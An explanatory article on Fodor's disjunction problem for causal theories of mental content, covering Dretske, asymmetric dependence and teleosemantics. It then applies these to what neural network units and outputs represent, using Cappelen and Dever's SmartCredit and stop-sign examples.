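# Fodor's disjunction problem and what the units of a neural network represent

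## What is the disjunction problem?

The disjunction problem is a difficulty in the philosophy of mind for theories on which an internal state means whatever causes it. Suppose that a certain state in an animal's brain usually occurs when the animal sees a horse, but that a cow in the dark sometimes causes it too. Most people would say that the state means "horse" and that the animal has mistaken the cow for a horse. But if the state means whatever causes it, it seems to mean "horse or cow in the dark", which is a disjunction (a statement of the form "A or B"). A cow in the dark fits that description, so the animal has made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984). He was writing about human thought, but the same difficulty arises for anyone who tries to work out what a part of an artificial neural network represents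 by looking at the inputs that activate it.

### Content without an interpreter

The content of a state is what the state is about, or what is the case if the state is correct. Its vehicle is the physical or computational state that has this content, such as a pattern of firing in some neurons. Different vehicles can have the same content, as "it is raining" and "il pleut" do. A state misrepresents when it occurs but its content does not fit the thing represented. This is possible only if something other than the state's cause on that occasion determines its content, because a state whose content shifted to fit each new cause could never be wrong.

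Many things have content only because people give it to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* mentions "%" and the red octagon that means "stop", which both depend on convention. Thoughts can hardly all get their content this way, since people need thoughts before they can agree on a convention. So if we explain why a state stands for horses by saying that someone interprets it that way, we still have to explain how the interpreter's own thoughts get their content.

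For this reason Fodor wanted a statement of the form "R represents S if and only if C", where the condition C contains no words like "means", "refers to", "believes" or "intends". He worried that meaning might never be explained as part of the natural order. He knew of only two kinds of condition that anyone had proposed, resemblance and causation, and he thought resemblance plainly wrong. If a picture resembles a tiger, the tiger also resembles the picture, yet the tiger does not represent the picture. And a thought about one tiger is not a thought about every other tiger that looks like it. Causation does better on both counts, because it runs in one direction and because, even if two tigers look identical, only one of them made a particular set of tracks.

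But causal theories have trouble explaining falsehood. Smoke means fire in the sense that where there is smoke there is fire, and spots mean measles in the same sense. Smoke can't falsely mean fire, because if there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. The sentence "Colleen has measles", by contrast, keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well. A causal theory of thought has to explain how the kind of meaning sentences have can arise from the kind smoke has.

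### Dretske's condition

Fred Dretske, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin (hence Fodor's title), made the most careful attempt to do this. He started from the mathematical theory of communication, which measures how much information passes between two points, and asked what information a particular signal carries. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the answer that he gave in his book of 1981:

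A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is the thing at the source, F is a property it may have, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if the probability of fuel, given the reading, is 1. The second half of the condition excludes what the receiver already knew. The probabilities must also reflect a lawful connection, not a coincidence. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if both are at 72°F, because the reading would have been the same if the other room had been colder.

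Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1 rather than, say, 0.9. First, with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F (probability 0.91) and the information that s is G (also 0.91) without carrying the information that s is both, since the probability of both together may be as low as 0.82. Second, information would get lost along a chain. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A only about 0.83 probable, even though each link is above the threshold. Third, someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say that they have the information that it is.

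The philosopher Patrick Suppes objected in *Probability and information*, a reply published alongside Dretske's summary, that almost nothing in real life meets this standard. Every particle counter has some false alarms and some misses, and it would be absurd to conclude that counting experiments convey no information. Suppes also thought that we should expect some decay from link to link in a chain. He has a point about instruments, but the example below suggests that a lower threshold would not help with error.

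Under this condition, information is always true, so no signal carries the information that s is F if s is not F. A signal also carries many pieces of information at once. Whatever carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and, as Dretske notes, that it is "a circle or a square". Dretske's account therefore includes disjunctions from the start. To give a thought a single content, Dretske picked out the most specific piece of information that the state carries.

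### Fodor's argument

Fodor first states the problem in general terms. If a condition S causes a state R, then S holds. If S is also the condition under which R is true, then R is true. So a causal theory seems able to give a state a truth condition only when that condition holds. Fodor does not think this argument is decisive by itself, so he considers the obvious reply, that a state gets its content from its usual cause and is false when something unusual causes it.

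Let R be a type of mental symbol that situations of type S regularly cause, so that R represents S. An error would then be an occurrence of R without S, which Fodor calls "wild". But something must cause the wild occurrences too, say situations of type T. Like S, T is sufficient but not necessary for R. R therefore correlates better with "S or T" than with either alone. If information consists in correlation, and representation in information, then R represents "S or T". An R caused by T is therefore true, so it isn't wild after all.

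The argument depends on the premise that a symbol represents what it correlates with best. Fodor argues that Dretske accepts this premise in a strong form, though a defender of Dretske might want to reject it. Dretske had discussed a planet with two liquids, H₂O and an indistinguishable substance called XYZ, and a person there who learns the word "water" only from samples of XYZ. On Dretske's view, this person's belief that something is water is the belief that it is H₂O or XYZ, because H₂O would have produced the same response if it had turned up. A second cause therefore counts if it would have set the symbol off, even if it never does. The problem remains, then, when no cow has yet passed by in the dark.

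Fodor returned to the problem in chapter 4 of his book *Psychosemantics* (1987), where he targeted what he called the crude causal theory. On this theory, a symbol expresses a property if, by natural law, all and only the instances of that property cause the symbol. The philosopher Robert Cummins, who discusses the chapter in *Covariance II*, points out that both "all" and "only" cause trouble. Fodor thought the problem with "all" was the worse of the two, since many cats never cause anyone to think "cat", but the disjunction problem concerns "only".

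Cummins also answers the objection that the route from a cat to the symbol for dogs should not count because it is unreliable. He says that any such route becomes reliable once the circumstances are described in enough detail, since the cat did produce the symbol in exactly those circumstances. Some mistakes are reliable even without a special description. A person who cannot tell shrews from mice will take shrews for mice every time. The crude theory treats these mistakes as true thoughts about mice or shrews rather than false thoughts about mice.

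Cases of error show the problem most vividly, though perhaps they aren't the only cases that do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describe someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. The person has made no mistake, but the question caused the thought, so a causal theory still has to explain why the thought is about dogs and not about dogs or questions. Fodor still thought some kind of causal theory was the best hope available, and he and others proposed several solutions.

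### A worked example

The example of the horse and the cow is not from Fodor's 1984 paper, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a state occurs 1,000 times, 950 times because of a horse and 50 times because of a cow in the dark, and that these frequencies reflect stable regularities. Of the 950 horses, 910 were in daylight and 40 were not. Three candidates for the content of the state compare as follows.

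| Candidate content | Occasions that fit | Probability given the state | Passes at 1? | Passes at 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse in daylight | 910 | 0.91 | no | yes |
| horse | 950 | 0.95 | no | yes |
| horse or cow in the dark | 1,000 | 1 | yes | yes |

"Horse" fails Dretske's own condition, while "horse or cow in the dark" and "animal" both pass. The disjunction is more specific than "animal", so on his account it is the content of the state, and all 1,000 occurrences are true.

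Lowering the threshold to 0.9 allows "horse" to pass, but the disjunction, which passes at 1, still passes too. Some further rule has to choose between them, and neither of the two rules already considered selects "horse". If the state means what it correlates with best, it means "horse or cow in the dark", as before. If it means the most specific thing that passes, the disjunction is ruled out, but so is "horse", because "horse in daylight" is more specific and passes at 0.91. The state would then be false whenever it occurred in response to a horse at dusk. With 950 horses and a threshold of 900, leaving out any group of up to 50 horses, such as the white ones, also gives a narrower content that passes.

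A lower threshold also makes content depend on where the animal lives. Suppose the animal moves to a district with more cows, so that cows in the dark cause 150 of every 1,000 occurrences. The probability of "horse" drops to 0.85, below the threshold, although nothing inside the animal has changed. Suppes may well be right that information comes in degrees, but a theory still needs something other than a probability to determine which causes count as mistakes.

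### The horse, the light or the retina

This question is easily confused with a second one, about which link in the causal chain from the horse to the brain state the state represents. The horse reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image sets off activity in the nerves. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the question about a dog, with the reflected light and the retinal projection as the rival candidates. Dretske's condition does not settle which link the state represents. He says that if a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries both pieces of information.

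Philosophers call this the distality problem. It would remain even for an animal that could not confuse a horse with anything else, because for that animal the horse, the light and the image might all have probability 1. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober therefore treat the disjunction and distality problems as separate. They call solving both "the hard problem", and they examine 8 basic purely probabilistic theories and 240 hybrids to see which can do it.

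The two do interact, as the 1,000 occurrences show. A cow in the dark presumably triggers the state because it casts the same kind of image on the retina as a horse does. "Retinal image of that kind" then fits all 1,000 occasions without an "or", so banning disjunctive contents would not be enough to make the state mean "horse". The state would be about the image, and again it would never be wrong.

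### Units, activations and features

An artificial neural network is made up of many units, or artificial neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. To find out what a unit represents, researchers often collect the inputs that activate it strongly and see what they have in common. Suppose a unit in an image model responds strongly to 1,000 pictures, 950 of horses and 50 of cows in the dark. A researcher who labels the unit "horse" has to count the 50 as mistakes by the network, while one who labels it "horse or cow in the dark" finds no mistakes. Another might call the unit polysemantic, which means that it responds to several unrelated things. All three labels fit the 1,000 pictures. Collecting more pictures in the same way would not decide between them, because the researcher could count each new picture of something other than a horse as another mistake or add it to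 the label. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue between a philosopher and an AI researcher, describes the same problem for directions, which are patterns of activation across many units. A direction that really did represent horses, but sometimes became active by mistake, could look polysemantic to anyone who considered only the inputs that activate it.

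## How have philosophers tried to make room for error?

To make room for error, a theory has to separate the causes that fix a state's content from those that merely trigger the state, without mentioning what the state means. Philosophers have tried to do this by appealing to when a cause occurs, the conditions it occurs in, how the causes depend on one another, or what the state is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of these approaches is generally accepted, and critics usually object that the explanation still relies on some notion of meaning.

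### Dretske's learning period

Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state gets its content while the animal is learning. A teacher shows the animal horses, close up and in good light, and makes sure that nothing else causes the state. By the end of training, the state carries the information that a horse is present, and this becomes its content. Once the teacher no longer controls what the animal sees, a cow in the dark may cause the state. The state still has the content that a horse is present, so it is false.

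Fodor called this move "ingenious but hopeless". He doubted that there is a moment when a learner stops practising with a symbol and starts using it in earnest. He also pointed out that the account covers only learned states, so it leaves no way for an innate state to be false.

His main objection would hold even if training had a definite end and the animal had made no mistakes before then. Suppose a cow in the dark sets off the state a week later. Presumably a cow in the dark would also have set it off during training. Dretske can't ignore what would have happened, because he himself counted H₂O towards the content of "water" for someone who had only ever met XYZ. If we count it here too, training established a correlation between the state and "horse or cow in the dark", so responding to the later cow this way is not a mistake.

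Dretske could count only what actually happened in training. That would exclude cows seen in the dark, but if every horse in training stood in daylight, his rule of choosing the most specific information would again yield "horse in daylight" rather than "horse".

Fodor considers a better reply on Dretske's behalf. If a cow in the dark had set off the state during training, the teacher would have corrected the animal, but the teacher would not have corrected it for responding to a horse. This separates horses from cows, but it makes the content depend on what the teacher intended to teach, and intentions themselves have content. Fodor rejects the reply for that reason, and he seems right to if it requires a teacher. Perhaps it doesn't, since an animal can also learn from a bad meal without anyone intending to teach it. Some later theories make use of this.

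### Normal conditions

Dennis Stampe, another of the Wisconsin philosophers, had suggested in 1977 that a representation stands for whatever would cause it in normal conditions. In one of his examples, twelve rings in a tree stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years if the weather was normal, since a tree may fail to add a ring in a drought year. In the same way, the animal's state would mean whatever causes it when the light is good, the distance is reasonable and the animal is not drugged. Cows that cause the state in the dark would not count toward its meaning, and error would happen only in bad conditions.

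The difficulty is to specify the normal conditions without mentioning content. When a voltmeter with corroded terminals reads zero, we take the reading to mean "no voltage", not "no voltage, or corroded terminals", because clean terminals are a background condition. Fodor says we know this because we know the meter is for measuring voltage, and that is its purpose because someone intended it to be. He contrasts the meter with a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies with both the air temperature and his body temperature. If we hold either temperature fixed, the diameter tracks the other. Nobody designed the coin to measure anything, and there seems to be no fact about which temperature it represents and which is a background condition.

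Even a complete list of normal conditions would leave two problems. First, if only horses set off the state in good light, the state might mean "horse", but it might also mean "horse in good light". Second, we would still need a reason to think that the state keeps the same content when conditions are bad. Fodor imagines insects boring rings into a tree. Even if rings that form normally represent the tree's age, the insects' rings might represent insect damage rather than misrepresent the age. Likewise, a state that means "horse" by day might mean "horse or cow" by night, in which case a cow that set it off at night would not produce an error.

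Another problem is that one thought can cause another even when conditions are perfect and nothing has gone wrong. For example, musing about horses may lead someone to think about cows. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, gives the example of someone who sees a currawong (an Australian bird), believes that there are no currawongs in Australia, and concludes that it must be a magpie. This could happen even in excellent light. With suitable background beliefs, almost anything could lead someone to think "magpie". Conditions in which only magpies cause that thought would therefore have to exclude an endless variety of beliefs, and we would have to describe those conditions without saying what any of the beliefs are about. Boghossian finds it incredible that such a description exists. His argument is persuasive for human thought, but it has less force for simple perceptual states, which background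 beliefs may hardly affect.

In 1984 Fodor still hoped that biology would supply the missing standard, with normal conditions being those in which the mechanisms of the mind work as they should. This had the surprising consequence that any belief formed in such conditions must be true, but he wrote that if this was the price of a workable theory, "we ought simply to pay it". He gave up the approach within a few years.

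### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's new theory appeared in *Psychosemantics* (1987), and he revised it in "A Theory of Content" (1990). It starts from an observation about mistakes. A cow in the dark makes the animal think "horse" only because horses make it think "horse". If horses had no such effect, the animal could hardly mistake a cow for one. The reverse does not hold, because an animal with better eyesight would stop confusing cows with horses and would still recognise horses. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence. Adapted to the example, the three conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out are as follows. A state R means "horse" if:

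1. it is a law that horses cause R;
2. whenever something other than a horse causes R, its power to do so depends on the power of horses to cause R, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at a single time.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dog, which salivates at a bell only because it used to salivate at food. Salivating is not a thought about food, and the bell response depends on the dog's past response to food.

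The theory needs no learning period and no ideal conditions. It also covers cases where something other than a dog makes people think of dogs without their making a mistake. For instance, the question about an animal named Fido makes people think of dogs only because dogs themselves make people think of dogs.

It is hard to see why a cow in the dark should be able to cause R, a physical event in a brain, only because horses can. Several critics have objected that Fodor can't explain this by saying that R means "horse" and that the animal having R mistakes the cow for a horse, because the dependence was supposed to explain meaning. He could say, without presupposing meaning, that the horse and the cow cast the same image on the retina, but then their effects both depend on the image, and neither depends on the other. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa add that an electrode in the right place could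 presumably produce R whether or not horses can, in which case almost any brain state would fail the second condition.

Boghossian restates the theory in terms of possible worlds, or ways things might have been. For R to mean "horse", there must be a world where horses cause R and nothing else does, and it must be closer to our own than any world where other things cause R and horses don't. We could reach the first kind of world by giving the animal better eyes. We could reach the second kind by leaving the animal alone and changing how horses look, perhaps with bright stripes, so that they no longer set off R but cows in the dark still do. The theory therefore needs the change to the eyes to count as smaller than the change to the horses, and it isn't obvious why it should.

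Fodor did offer a way to measure closeness, using water and XYZ. A world where people could tell the two apart and used "water" only for XYZ would differ from ours both in people's powers of detection and in their disposition to use the word for the same kind of stuff as their local samples. A world where they used it only for H₂O would differ just in their powers of detection, so that world is closer. Boghossian replies that the changes in detection may not be equal. A slight alteration to the nose might let people smell XYZ, while H₂O might be very hard to detect reliably. The XYZ world could then be closer, judged by physical changes alone. Fodor could give more weight to the change in what people intend by the word, but then the measure of closeness would depend on content.

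On this theory, R also seems to represent the wrong link in the causal chain. Suppose that horses can affect the animal only through a certain look. If that look stopped causing R, horses would stop causing it too. But if horses changed their appearance, the old look would still cause R. The effect of horses therefore depends on the effect of the look, and not the reverse, so by Fodor's own test R represents the look. Fodor answered that there is no single look. Given the right beliefs, almost any whiff or glimpse can make someone think of a cow, and he denied that a simple symbol could mean an endless list of such things. This reply doesn't work for a creature that has only one way of detecting something. Where there are many ways, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that there may be no basic law for the others to depend on, since horces could still cause R by other routes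 if one look stopped causing it.

Things that nobody can tell apart cause a similar problem. People once used the name "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If either had failed to set off the thought of jade, the other would have failed too, so the dependence ran both ways. Mariano argues in *Double Disjunctivitis* that there are two disjunction problems, because one property may be lawfully connected to several symbols, just as one symbol may be lawfully connected to several properties.

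### Teleosemantics

A heart that can no longer pump blood still has the function of pumping blood, which is why we say there is something wrong with it. Teleosemantics explains misrepresentation in a similar way. A state's content depends on a function, and error is possible because things don't always perform their functions. On most versions, the heart's function is whatever past hearts did that led natural selection to preserve them. Biological functions therefore don't depend on anyone's intentions, so they avoid the trouble with the voltmeter.

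Dretske adopted this approach in 1986, when he proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) discusses, was a kind of ocean bacterium that thrives only without oxygen. Tiny magnets inside the bacteria steer them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud that contains little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim upwards and die. This is an error only if the function of the magnets is to indicate mud without oxygen. There is also good reason to think their function is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north, since that is how they guided the bacteria to the mud, and they still indicated that direction correctly when the bar magnet was nearby.

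Dretske concluded that a creature's state has determinate content only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. There would then be no fixed list of nearer signals, such as magnetic fields or dim light, for the state to represent instead. But this requirement seems to rule out error in innate perception, and by 1988 he no longer appeared to apply it generally.

In a 1984 book, Ruth Millikan focused more on how an animal uses the state. She distinguished the system that produces a representation from the system that responds to it, which she called its consumer. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. On her theory, the slap's meaning depends on what had to be true on the past occasions when diving helped beavers survive. There had to be danger, so the slap means that there is danger at that place and time.

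The slap can mean this even if many slaps are false alarms, provided the true ones were useful often enough. This is an advantage over theories that depend on a probability. Suppose the animal in the horse example responds to its state by joining the herd in front of it, and its ancestors gained protection from horses but not from cows. The state can then mean "horse" whether cows in the dark cause 50 or 500 of every 1,000 occurrences.

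### The frog

Fodor thought that functions would be indeterminate in the cases where a theory of content needed them. A frog snaps its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which is how it catches flies. Suppose that the flies near the frog are all small, dark and moving, and that nothing else there is. Then natural selection cannot have favoured snapping at flies without equally favouring snapping at small, dark, moving things. We can describe the function either way, but if the content depends on which description we choose, it isn't a natural fact about the frog.

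Defenders of teleosemantics have answered that the choice isn't arbitrary, though they disagree about what the frog represents, and so about what counts as a mistake. Millikan says it represents food, because only food explains how snapping benefited past frogs. Karen Neander says it represents something small, dark and moving. She argues that a frog's visual system does not respond to an object's nutritional value, and that selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that past frogs lacked. Manolo Martínez prefers "fly", the natural kind that explains why those properties usually occur together.

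| What the frog snaps at | "frog food" (Millikan) | "small, dark, moving thing" (Neander) | "fly" (Martínez) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | correct | correct | correct |
| a small, dark, edible beetle flying past | correct | correct | mistaken |
| a small, dark pellet rolling past | mistaken | correct | mistaken |
| an experimenter's hand | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

The last row is based on real behaviour. Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch hands, and even their own limbs, so Neander's theory does leave room for error.

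Neander also offers an answer to the question about the causal chain. A visual system that responds to objects must also respond to the light they reflect, and selection favoured both responses. But it favoured the response to light because that was a means of responding to objects, not the reverse. This resembles Fodor's asymmetry, except that the history of selection explains why it holds. Critics have questioned whether this addition is consistent with the rest of the theory. The horse example also raises a problem. If the animal's eyes respond only to an outline that horses and dark cows share, the state presumably means "thing with that outline", and the animal isn't wrong about the cow.

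Millikan's theory has odd consequences too, as Paul Pietroski showed with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation makes the kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to look at red things. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things cause in a kimu means that no snorf are nearby. Yet a modern kimu may never have met a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and argues that a state need not represent its cause, since no animal can see that something is nutritious. Neander's theory, by contrast, implies that the kimu represent red.

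Another option is to accept that the content of mental states is indeterminate. Rosenberg (2013) takes Fodor's argument to show this, and he thinks neuroscience will be better off without the demand for determinate content, which it could never meet. This may be tolerable for frogs, but if nothing settles whether the frog represents food or small, dark, moving things, then nothing settles whether it is mistaken about the pellet.

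Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a difficulty for Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. Perhaps nothing is really coloured, in which case our experience of colour is wrong in the same way every time. Theories that tie a state's content to the things it has tracked have trouble allowing this. Marc Artiga agreed that teleosemantics can't allow clean cases of this sort, but denied that this counts against it. In reply, Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, argues among other things that someone who thinks of heaviness as something objects have in themselves might expect a rock to be just as hard to lift on the Moon. To explain that mistake, Mendelovici argues, we have to say that the person represents a property that nothing has.

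### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produced an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, would talk and act just as Davidson did. But natural selection did not produce Swampman, and he has never learned anything. If functions come from history, nothing in his brain has a function, and he has no beliefs, true or false. Many people find this very hard to accept. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, attributes the controversy over teleological theories to their claim that an organism's past affects the content of its present thoughts.

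Millikan and Neander reply that our intuition that Swampman could have beliefs is wrong. People in 1700 could easily have imagined water that wasn't H₂O, even though such water is impossible, and Millikan and Neander think a Swampman with beliefs is impossible in the same way. David Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics is about what beliefs are in the actual world, so it doesn't matter if Swampman could have had some. Peter Schulte objects that even the possibility of a thinking Swampman is incompatible with the aim of reducing content to something else. Bence Nanay avoids the problem by defining functions without appeal to history. On his account, a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, but this view has attracted heavy criticism.

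As the Swampman case illustrates, the historical view implies that someone who knew everything about how a brain works now would still not know what its states represent, or whether they represent anything.

### Functions from learning and feedback

Natural selection is also too slow to explain most human concepts. As Fodor objected, it is hard to believe that selection shaped exactly which neurons respond to dogs, and nobody inherited a state for skyscrapers. Millikan, Papineau and Dretske all allowed for functions that arise within a lifetime. Nicholas Shea developed this idea further in a 2018 book, calling his theory "varitel semantics".

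Shea starts from what a system achieves. The system must produce some outcome robustly, that is, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes barely meets this requirement, and one that responds only to temperature doesn't. Something must also have stabilised the outcome, such as natural selection, learning, or the outcome's contribution to this particular system's survival. Shea also accepts functions that come from design. Finally, the system must produce the outcome through internal components that stand in useful relations to its surroundings. A component may correlate with something outside the system, or the relations among several components may mirror relations in the world, as those among points on a map do.

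Feedback can therefore play the role of Dretske's teacher without depending on a teacher's intentions. Suppose that an animal learns to approach horses because doing so has repeatedly kept it safe. The state that guides its approach correlated with horses, and this correlation helps to explain why the behaviour worked and why the animal kept it up. When a cow in the dark triggers the state, the condition that explained the earlier successes is missing, so the state misrepresents. Horse-like outlines were also present on those earlier occasions, but they don't explain the successes because outlines offer no protection. Even Swampman's internal states would presumably begin to acquire functions once they had helped him to survive for a while.

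Because Shea's theory relies on explanation, it is open to an objection that critics first made against Millikan. A frog benefits from a fly only if the fly carries no infection and no crow is standing nearby. If content includes everything that explains success, the frog's state might mean "uninfected food with no crow about", which is absurdly specific. Millikan replies that the frog's eyes receive no signals that carry information about infections or crows, so its visual system can't have the function of producing states that match such conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether Shea's theory has the same problem. It also reports a complaint from Michael Rescorla and others that Shea's requirements are so weak that systems which represent nothing would meet them.

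## Can a network's training fix what it represents?

Nobody recorded what natural selection favoured in frogs, so Millikan and Neander have to infer it. The developers of an artificial network can record the examples used to train it, how they scored its outputs, and how each score changed its weights (the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another). If content depends on history, a network's content should be easier to work out than a frog's. But even a complete record may fit both the claim that a unit represents "horse" and the claim that it represents "horse or cow in the dark".

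### What a credit score means

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024, first published in 2021), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever ask what gives a network's outputs their meaning. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that assesses loan applicants. It processes data about an applicant called Lucie, and its output seems to mean that she is high risk.

The words on the screen don't settle what a network represents, because a programmer chose them and could have made the same network switch on a red light instead. In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever stress that a system that prints "Lucie is high risk" could be expressing contents of its own in our words. Nikhil Mahant writes in a review of *Making AI Intelligible* that the book's essential premise is that a network's outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding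 human sentences. The book tries to explain how they could. Cappelen and Dever give the opposing view to Alfred, an imaginary sceptic who thinks the outputs have no content.

Their theory is about outputs, and they leave a network's internal states, such as the activation of a single unit, for later work. Several of their examples are cases of the disjunction problem, though they never use that name and cite Fodor only on the frog.

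### Why not look inside?

In chapter 4, Cappelen and Dever consider and reject the view that networks represent "massively disjunctive properties". On such a view, SmartCredit's output "high risk" would mean that the applicant has one of the combinations of input values that lead to that output. In principle, someone could list all these combinations by examining SmartCredit's computation.

The list includes every input that produces the output, so the output could never be false. If SmartCredit turned down a careful saver because of a quirk in its weights, her data would be on the list, and the output would be true of her. The list also contains nothing about repaying loans, which is what the bank wants to know about. And it would change slightly whenever the developers trained the network further, even if the bank kept using the output as before.

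Cappelen and Dever look instead to the network's environment and how people use it. This approach, called externalism, comes from work on human language. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to a person because someone once gave that person the name and later speakers passed it on. A speaker can therefore refer to someone while being wrong about nearly everything that person did. However, Kripke's account involves things a network may lack, such as an intention to use a name in the same way as other people. Cappelen and Dever replace these human details with something more general. They treat the naming ceremony as one example of anchoring, which is whatever first connects a term to the thing it is about.

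### Training as an anchor

In chapter 5, Cappelen and Dever propose that training can anchor SmartCredit's output. Suppose the developers collect the records of past borrowers and label some "high risk". The network produces an output for each borrower, and a scoring function compares the outputs with the labels. The developers then adjust the weights to improve the score and repeat the process many times. On this proposal, the output means "high risk" because training scored it against cases with that label.

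This allows for plenty of error. The network might learn to rely on an applicant's postcode, which is a poor guide to whether a particular person will repay. Its mistakes would still be wrong answers about who is high risk, rather than right answers about who lives where, because the property that the labels stood for fixes what its output represents.

The proposal resembles Dretske's learning period, with the labels in place of the teacher, and Fodor's objection to the teacher applies to the labels. They mean "high risk" because the people who wrote them meant that, so the explanation starts from something that already has content. Cappelen and Dever can accept this, since they want to explain how a network's outputs get their meaning, not how there can be meaning at all. That seems reasonable for a bank's software, because the borrowers' records came from people whose thoughts were about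 risk, however those thoughts got their content.

### Three mislabelled borrowers

Labels can be wrong, though. Suppose three people in the training data, A, B and C, were labelled "high risk" but were not, and training scored the network against those labels too. The network's output might then mean "high risk", or it might mean "high risk or one of A, B and C". The second reading fits every label in training, while the first fits all but three. Cappelen and Dever leave open which reading is right.

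Kripke faced a similar problem with the word "gold". He supposed that people fixed its meaning by pointing to samples, a few of which might have been fool's gold. "Gold" would then apply to the substance that almost all the samples had in common. If anchoring works like this, SmartCredit's output means "high risk", and the labels on A, B and C were mistakes. But this answer works only if mistakes are rare. Suppose that loan officers had given the label to everyone from a certain district, and that these people made up a third of all the "high risk" cases. High risk might then no longer be common to almost all the samples, and it isn't clear whether the network would be misclassifying later applicants from that district or correctly detecting a property that nobody meant to teach it.

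Appealing to what the officers were trying to record would give a definite answer. They were trying to record risk, so the output means "high risk" however badly they recorded it. But the output's content then comes from the officers' intentions, and the training does much less to determine it.

### The bitcoin speculators

Anchoring also depends on the scoring function. Cappelen and Dever point out that a different scoring function might anchor the output to the odder property of being either a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk non-speculator. A bitcoin speculator would have this property even if they were able to repay a loan.

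Cappelen and Dever exclude this rival with a tie-breaker from chapter 4. Timothy Williamson had suggested that we should interpret speakers in the way that has them knowing the most. It is doubtful whether SmartCredit knows anything, so Cappelen and Dever consider the people who interpret it instead. When two theories of content compete, we should prefer the one on which interpreters gain more knowledge. A bank that learns from SmartCredit that Lucie is high risk can use that information. If it learns only that she is either a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk non-speculator, it still has to find out which.

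This rule may count against disjunctions less than it seems to. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for loans, of whom 100 are high risk, 40 speculate in bitcoin, and 10 are in both groups. The disjunctive property then applies to 130 people, including 30 speculators who are not high risk. If the network flags only the 100 high-risk applicants, the tie-breaker gives the answer that Cappelen and Dever want. "High risk" is true of everyone the network flags and of nobody else, while the disjunction is less informative and applies to 30 people the network did not flag.

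But suppose the network flags all 130 people. If the bank takes the output to mean "high risk", 30 of its beliefs are false. The other 100 are true, but they may not count as knowledge, because the bank would have believed the same of a careful speculator. On the disjunctive reading, all 130 beliefs are true, and the bank can work out that about 77% of the people flagged are high risk. It is at least debatable which reading gives the bank more knowledge.

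Cappelen and Dever apply the tie-breaker only to the bitcoin case, and it would not obviously help with A, B and C. If the output means "high risk or one of A, B and C", a bank that knows Lucie is none of the three can infer that she is high risk. The bank loses nothing in her case and avoids false beliefs about A, B and C. But a bank that had never heard of the three would not think to interpret the output this way, so the rule may have to count only the knowledge that real interpreters could get, given what they already believe.

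### Does the content then depend on us?

Cappelen and Dever accept that what an output means can vary to some extent with the aims of the people who interpret it. A lender who wants to avoid losses and an economist who studies borrowing might have reason to interpret the same network differently.

The tie-breaker is for choosing between theories of content, such as the theory that training anchors a network's outputs, and interpreters affect what an output means only through that choice. Once we have chosen a theory, the training record determines what a particular output means, and a clerk who thinks "high risk" means "dishonest" is wrong.

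Even so, Fodor could not have used this solution, because his condition for representation was not supposed to mention what anyone believes or knows. Depending on people's beliefs and knowledge seems much less troubling for software that people build and use for their own purposes. It would be harder to accept for a unit deep inside a network, since nobody designed the unit for a particular purpose and no user ever sees it.

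### Stop signs and adversarial images

We can avoid all these choices by denying that outputs have content. Perhaps SmartCredit's outputs are only evidence of how likely people are to repay, as spots are evidence of measles, and a bank can use them once it has checked how reliable they are. Cappelen and Dever discuss this view in chapter 8.

They reply with the example of a network that detects stop signs. Its developers trained it on pictures of roads, but it responds to some complicated property of the pixels, which they call S. In ordinary pictures, S and stop signs nearly always occur together. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Such an image might have property S but contain no stop sign. People regard the network's response as an error, and many engineers work on preventing such errors.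 But it is an error only if the network was detecting stop signs. If the network was detecting S, it classified the image correctly, and if its outputs were evidence with no content, they could be neither right nor wrong.

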